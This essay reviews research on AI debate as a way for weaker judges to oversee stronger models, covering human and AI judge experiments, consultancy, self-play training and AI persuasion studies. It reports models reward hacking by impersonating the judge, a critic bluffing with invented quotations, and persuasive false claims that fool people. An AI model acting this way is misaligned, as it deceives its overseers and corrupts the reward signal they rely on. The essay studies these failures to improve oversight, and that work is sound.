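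Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, went further by giving the debaters no private text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged only one debate or consultancy. About half began with a false general belief about the topic.

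Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group had 92 judges and the consultancy group had 80, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the debate group's final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, so those judges may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points behind, so it had more mistakes to correct. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final accuracies isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.25).

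Two other groups in the same study judged a debate alone before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence therefore points towards a modest benefit for people who have to rely on short arguments and have no text to check.

Carro and colleagues also ran a jury-like experiment in which two to four people judged a debate individually, then discussed it for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining individual judgements by vote worked better, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Cooper and colleagues had wondered whether deliberation would help their mock jurors. It didn't help these judges, though a few minutes of online discussion is a poor substitute for a day of jury deliberation.

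The same kind of debates had mixed effects on AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Researchers therefore can't assume that a result with human judges will hold for models, or the reverse.

### Reading tasks, hidden text and assigned answers

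Most of the favourable results come from questions that a few sentences can settle. Michael and colleagues' human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. An experienced doctor's judgement may rest on thousands of past patients, and a few quotations would not convey it. Khan and colleagues also left open whether their method would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature.

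Hiding the story from the judge made the debaters better informed than the judge, but not better at reasoning. Any of the judges could have understood the story if allowed to read it. A judge facing a much more capable AI system might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the argument, as the mock jurors were when an expert testified in technical language.

Khan and colleagues' early tests without hidden text were discouraging. On general-knowledge questions, debates between GPT-4 debaters didn't make Claude 2, a weaker model, more accurate than it was alone. When GPT-4 judged its own debates, it was less accurate than without them on nine of ten question sets. These models are now old, and Carro and colleagues did find a gain for people without hidden text. But people judging unfamiliar scientific topics mostly lacked facts they could have looked up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges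 Reward Stronger Models* cites research by Engels and colleagues in which debate did better than three other oversight games at a given gap in ability, but the success rates of all four fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

The experiments also guaranteed that one of two answers was right and that someone would defend it. Two real AI debaters might defend different wrong answers or agree on the same one, leaving the judge no correct answer to choose. Assigning a consultant the wrong answer also makes consultancy easy to beat. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were slightly less accurate after hearing from a consultant than before, so debate's seven-point gain over the judges' own first answers is better evidence for debate than its ten-point lead over consultancy.

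## Does AI debate escape the faults of human contests?

Lawyers and tournament teams argue for whichever side they get, often against an opponent who is much better or much worse than they are. Proponents of AI debate expect it to avoid both problems, because debaters choose their own answers and train against copies of themselves. These differences might make AI debate more reliable than a trial, but they also make trials a worse guide to AI debate. When one lawyer is much better than the other, the verdict is little evidence of how a contest between equals would turn out, whether or not the verdict was correct.

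### Why experiments still assign wrong answers

In the 2018 design, a debater may agree with the opponent. Researchers testing judges can't easily allow this, because on questions the model usually gets right, both debaters would defend the right answer and almost any judge would score well.

The problem is worse with a lone adviser, a setup called consultancy. Suppose a model picks the right answer to 84% of questions and then argues for its choice. A judge who always agrees with it will be right 84% of the time without weighing the arguments. If the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, the same judge will be right only 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues therefore ran consultancy on every question twice, once for each answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a tendency to agree in GPT-4-Turbo,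 which sided with the consultant 72% of the time before they trained it to judge.

One drawback of assigning sides is that current models can be bad at lying. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words. If that training also makes models worse at defending falsehoods, experiments will show a larger advantage for the truth than it would have against better liars.

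### When the model picks its own side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine collections. Three collections came with articles that the judge couldn't see, five covered subjects like mathematics, logic and science with no hidden text, and one included images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, though only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

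When debaters were assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every type of question. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped every judge except the weakest on questions about an article hidden from the judge. On other questions, it helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

The researchers then examined cases where the model argued for the answer it believed. It chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% without one, and 71% with images. Judges did slightly better after hearing from the model alone than after a debate when it chose correctly, but much better after a debate when it chose wrongly. Judges who heard only the model were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones.

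These invented figures show why that matters for training. They assume that the model chooses correctly 84% of the time.

| | Judge accepts a right choice | Judge accepts a wrong choice | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone adviser | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Debate | 80% | 50% | 75% |

The lone adviser leads to slightly more accurate verdicts here, but training on those verdicts would not teach the model to favor true answers, since wrong answers are rewarded as much as right ones. In debate, right answers win 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Letting the model choose its side therefore seems to help most when an opponent can challenge that choice.

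The experiment tested only part of what the 2018 paper proposed. Kenton and colleagues selected, from their assigned-side debates, those where a debater's side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. The model could not choose the answer that seemed likely to win. Its opponent had to take the other side, so whenever the model was right, the opponent had to defend a false answer. The researchers suggested a further experiment in which both debaters could choose the same answer.

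### What the reward does to a free choice

Later work at Google DeepMind removed assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both Alice and Bob on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, and Bob comments on it. A weaker model with fixed weights then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

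The researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. Instead, he pointed to steps Alice had skipped, or he quibbled about ambiguous wording in the problem. He learned the same behaviour when the researchers told him to give the strongest evidence against her.

A debater's freedom to tell the truth depends on whether the scoring lets truthful debaters win. When the judge rules only on Alice's answer, Bob scores almost nothing if he admits that she is right. He is then in much the same position as a lawyer with an assigned side, whatever his instructions are. In the 2018 game, by contrast, both debaters could give the same answer, and the judge could still choose between them by the quality of their statements.

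Alice had that freedom, and her results were more encouraging. In one experiment, the researchers told her to give wrong final answers. She obeyed at first and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Unlike a lawyer with a guilty client, she could switch to the correct side, and as training continued she ignored the instruction and solved the problems. She eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary training.

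Her recovery is good evidence that a debater with a free choice can learn to abandon falsehoods. It is weaker evidence for debate in particular, because a model trained without Bob also learned to ignore the instruction. The test was also mild, since a model that had learned to deceive people during earlier training might be harder to change than one instructed to answer wrongly.

### Are copies of one model evenly matched?

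Self-play might teach both copies of a model to mislead the judge, so researchers need to check what the debaters learn. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports an early attempt that used self-play and a judge trained on questions with known answers. According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael, that work did not significantly increase the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried again with a small Llama 3 model and the science-fiction stories from earlier experiments. Each debater was assigned a side and spoke twice. For training data, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate after each. They trained the model to prefer versions that left the judge more confident in the side the model was arguing. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts.

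The model's win rate against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

During training, debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had received no such training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

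Refutation seems to have contributed little to these results. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after seeing separate cases for both answers with no replies, and 77% after a debate. This supports presenting both sides, but it barely tests the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

Two copies of a model can also be unevenly matched if the rules favour one role. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Alice was the same model but could do little about it. This resembles Hubinger's worry that attacking and defending may not be equally hard. Limiting Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words restored the balance.

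With that limit, debate prevented some reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task. When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90% of her answers. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob was there to criticise her, she did not develop these habits and her accuracy held up.

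| Training method | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob's critiques | 74.7% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with an answer key. The researchers cared more about the stability than about the two-point gain. In real use, developers would have no answer key to show when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't stop training at the right moment.

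They also made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, even though her replies were poorly argued and relied on capital letters and accusations. Her own accuracy almost matched the result with the normal judge and no reply. In the 2024 study, by contrast, extra turns had made no significant difference.

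Other training experiments have been less successful. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that debate improved Alice's answers, but Bob learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. The DeepMind team suspected that the problems had been too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially. But the DeepMind researchers also think that debaters will fool the judge by default unless designers restrict them.

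An even match also doesn't ensure that the debaters know enough to help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even this advantage may not be enough. When the DeepMind team used an answer key to train Bob, he learned to recognise correct solutions quite well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

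### How much persuasion can human judgement withstand?

Designers can make the debaters equally capable, but making the judge as capable as the debaters would defeat the purpose of AI debate. If AI systems become much better at arguing than any lawyer, experience with human advocates may be of little use in predicting how judges will cope.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning serves mainly to justify ourselves to others, persuade them and assess what they tell us, and that it is less suited to working things out alone. If they are right, AI debate uses human reasoning for something it is good at, which is one reason for optimism. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found the theory fairly convincing and summarised it as the claim that explicit reasoning evolved primarily to win arguments.

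Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, called this "obviously false". He argued that the first person born able to appreciate a new and better kind of argument would not win arguments with that ability, because nobody else would find the new kind convincing yet. The ability might even be a handicap, since the person would misjudge what persuades others. The ability to recognise a good argument must therefore have been useful for some other reason before anyone could exploit it to win. Yudkowsky added that if arguments were only for winning, there would be no reason for the arguments people accept to help them build a spaceship.

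Ngo replied that his summary might have been misleading, and that he had meant a contest in which speakers try to persuade and listeners try to tell better arguments from worse ones. Another commenter found Yudkowsky's objection convincing against Ngo's original wording, but didn't know Mercier and Sperber's work well enough to say whether it took a subtler position. On either account, people have some ability to judge arguments.

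Yudkowsky's other argument is more important for AI debate, because it concerns the limits of that ability. People's defences against bad arguments developed against persuaders of roughly human skill. He imagined an AI system that produces sentences and learns from how highly people rate them. A rating U combines the sentence's real value V with an error D, so

U = V + D.

Searching for the highest ratings finds sentences with high V, but also sentences that people badly overrate. If V and D are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected value of a sentence with rating u is

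u × var(V) / [var(V) + var(D)],

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a sentence with a rating of 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the errors have ten times the variance of the real values, a sentence with a rating of 11 has an expected value of only 1. A wider search is also more likely to reach unfamiliar sentences, for which people's ratings may be much less reliable. Yudkowsky concluded that a strong enough search would "break" the person doing the rating, in ways that nobody could predict in detail.

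A verdict in AI debate is also a human rating, but each debater faces an opponent who can also search for persuasive tricks. Suppose the honest debater would win by one point without tricks, and tricks add a random amount to the score difference. If tricks help both sides equally on average and their combined effect has a standard deviation of one point, the honest debater wins 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of ten points, that falls to 54%. Even this small advantage could push training towards honesty, as in the Elo example. But if tricks help the liar by two points more on average, with a standard deviation of one point, the honest debater wins only 16% of the time and training rewards lying.

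The crucial question is therefore whether better debaters find more tricks for false answers than for true ones. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to worry that they do, but it doesn't settle the question because the system he imagined had no opponent.

One commenter who replied to Yudkowsky accepted his reasoning and saw it as a point in favour of debate, which might let people judge more complex arguments before their judgement failed. Debate would still fail eventually, but it might first help researchers find a better method. Another commenter suggested having people judge single steps separately, as in a mathematical proof, so that no judge faces a long, seductive case. A third doubted that this would work for moral questions. In Go, everyone knows the rules and how to score the final position, so a strong player only has to search for good moves. People have no such rules for moral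 arguments, and a search for winning ones may find the places where human judgement is weakest.

### AI systems against debate champions

AI systems have already persuaded people better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten British policy positions they would argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

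Members of the public rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a debater or an AI system, and rated it again. Debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. It still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI system write messages of about the same length as the debaters' and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. It had previously averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. Under these limits, it tied with the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval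 −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI system's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

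This was one-sided persuasion, closer to consultancy than to debate, with nobody to point out the AI system's false claims or supply the facts it left out. The researchers also measured changes in opinion on policy questions, not whether people reached a right answer. The results don't show that AI debate would fail, but people in the study were poor at spotting falsehoods by themselves, so a debate would rely heavily on the opponent to expose them.

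The study also weakens any forecast based on courts or tournaments, because jurors and tournament judges have been evaluating human advocates. AI systems can now beat some of the best of those advocates in written conversation.

The effect of the limits is somewhat reassuring for designers, and it fits with what the DeepMind team found about Bob's critiques. But Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so we can't tell from their experiment which mattered more. A judge reading a finished transcript doesn't have to keep up with fast replies, so a length limit alone might help AI debate less than the two limits together helped in the chats. It would also leave an honest debater less room to explain a subtle error.

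Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading wouldn't protect AI debate, because training would use the judge's verdict long before the effect faded.

### The objections that Hobbhahn withdrew

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the gap between debaters and judges with a thought experiment. He tries to convince someone from 1800 that he played the video game Fortnite that day, while an equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. The listener has never heard of computers or the internet and cannot check that they exist.

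Hobbhahn broadly favoured debate but listed several conditions he thought it needed. His objection about simple falsehoods and complicated truths came up in connection with tournaments. He also revised his other objections after discussing them with Shah.

| Hobbhahn's objection | Shah's reply | Hobbhahn's revised view |
|---|---|---|
| The judge may not have time to check every part of a complicated claim | The opponent has to choose one part to attack, so the debate follows a single path | Withdrew the objection |
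| Some ideas may be beyond any human judge | Above some threshold of ability, a judge can follow any idea through debate | Withdrew it in principle, but expected practical trouble if an explanation took generations |
| Judges may be careless or biased | Judges in AI safety would have good intentions and clear incentives | Thought it mostly irrelevant |
| A debater may deceive the judge | An equally capable opponent gains by exposing the deception | Thought it depended on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie |

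Shah's replies are strongest where they rely on something designers control, such as the choice of judges. Good intentions don't remove every bias, though, and Hobbhahn still thought bias could occasionally affect the results.

The reply about a threshold of ability is harder to assess, because nobody knows where the threshold is. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic puzzles on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had picked the wrong debater. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not take this into account. A person might do better on such puzzles, but these cases show that a debater can refute a lie and still lose, even when the judge is the same model as the debaters.

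The worry Hobbhahn held longest was about timing. Suppose current physics is badly mistaken and both debaters know it. The honest debater needs time to explain a new theory, while the dishonest one can argue from textbooks the judge already trusts. If the judge stops early, the dishonest debater wins. Shah's answer about simple falsehoods eventually persuaded him here too, because the honest debater can point out flaws in the old theory before explaining the new one. This reduces the problem, but the judge still has to keep listening, and the judges in Michael and colleagues' study sometimes stopped too early.

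### Which way each difference cuts

A difference from human contests can favour AI debate, weaken the human precedent, or do both.

| Difference | Does it favour AI debate? | Does it weaken the human precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters choose their answers | Yes, if the rules let a debater win by agreeing with the truth | Yes |
| Debaters are copies of one model | Yes, if neither role has an advantage | Yes, especially for trials with unequal lawyers |
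| Debaters train on many thousands of verdicts | It can teach them honest answers or the judge's weaknesses | Yes |
| Debaters may be more persuasive than any person | Not by itself | Yes |
| Designers can choose judges and limit the length of arguments | Yes, if they choose well | Yes, for untrained jurors and unrestricted speeches |

Even the last of these advantages takes some skill to use. Carro and colleagues found that when similar AI judges discussed a debate as a panel, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. Adding more copies of the same judge could therefore make the verdicts worse.

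The differences between human contests and AI debate weaken the comparison for both critics and proponents. AI debate may not repeat the mistakes of trials with unequal lawyers, and judges who coped with human experts may not cope with much more persuasive AI systems. The failures of human contests may carry over more readily than their successes. If a juror believes a bad argument from an ordinary lawyer, a more persuasive, dishonest AI debater could probably use the same argument, and the debate would then depend on an equally persuasive opponent to expose it.
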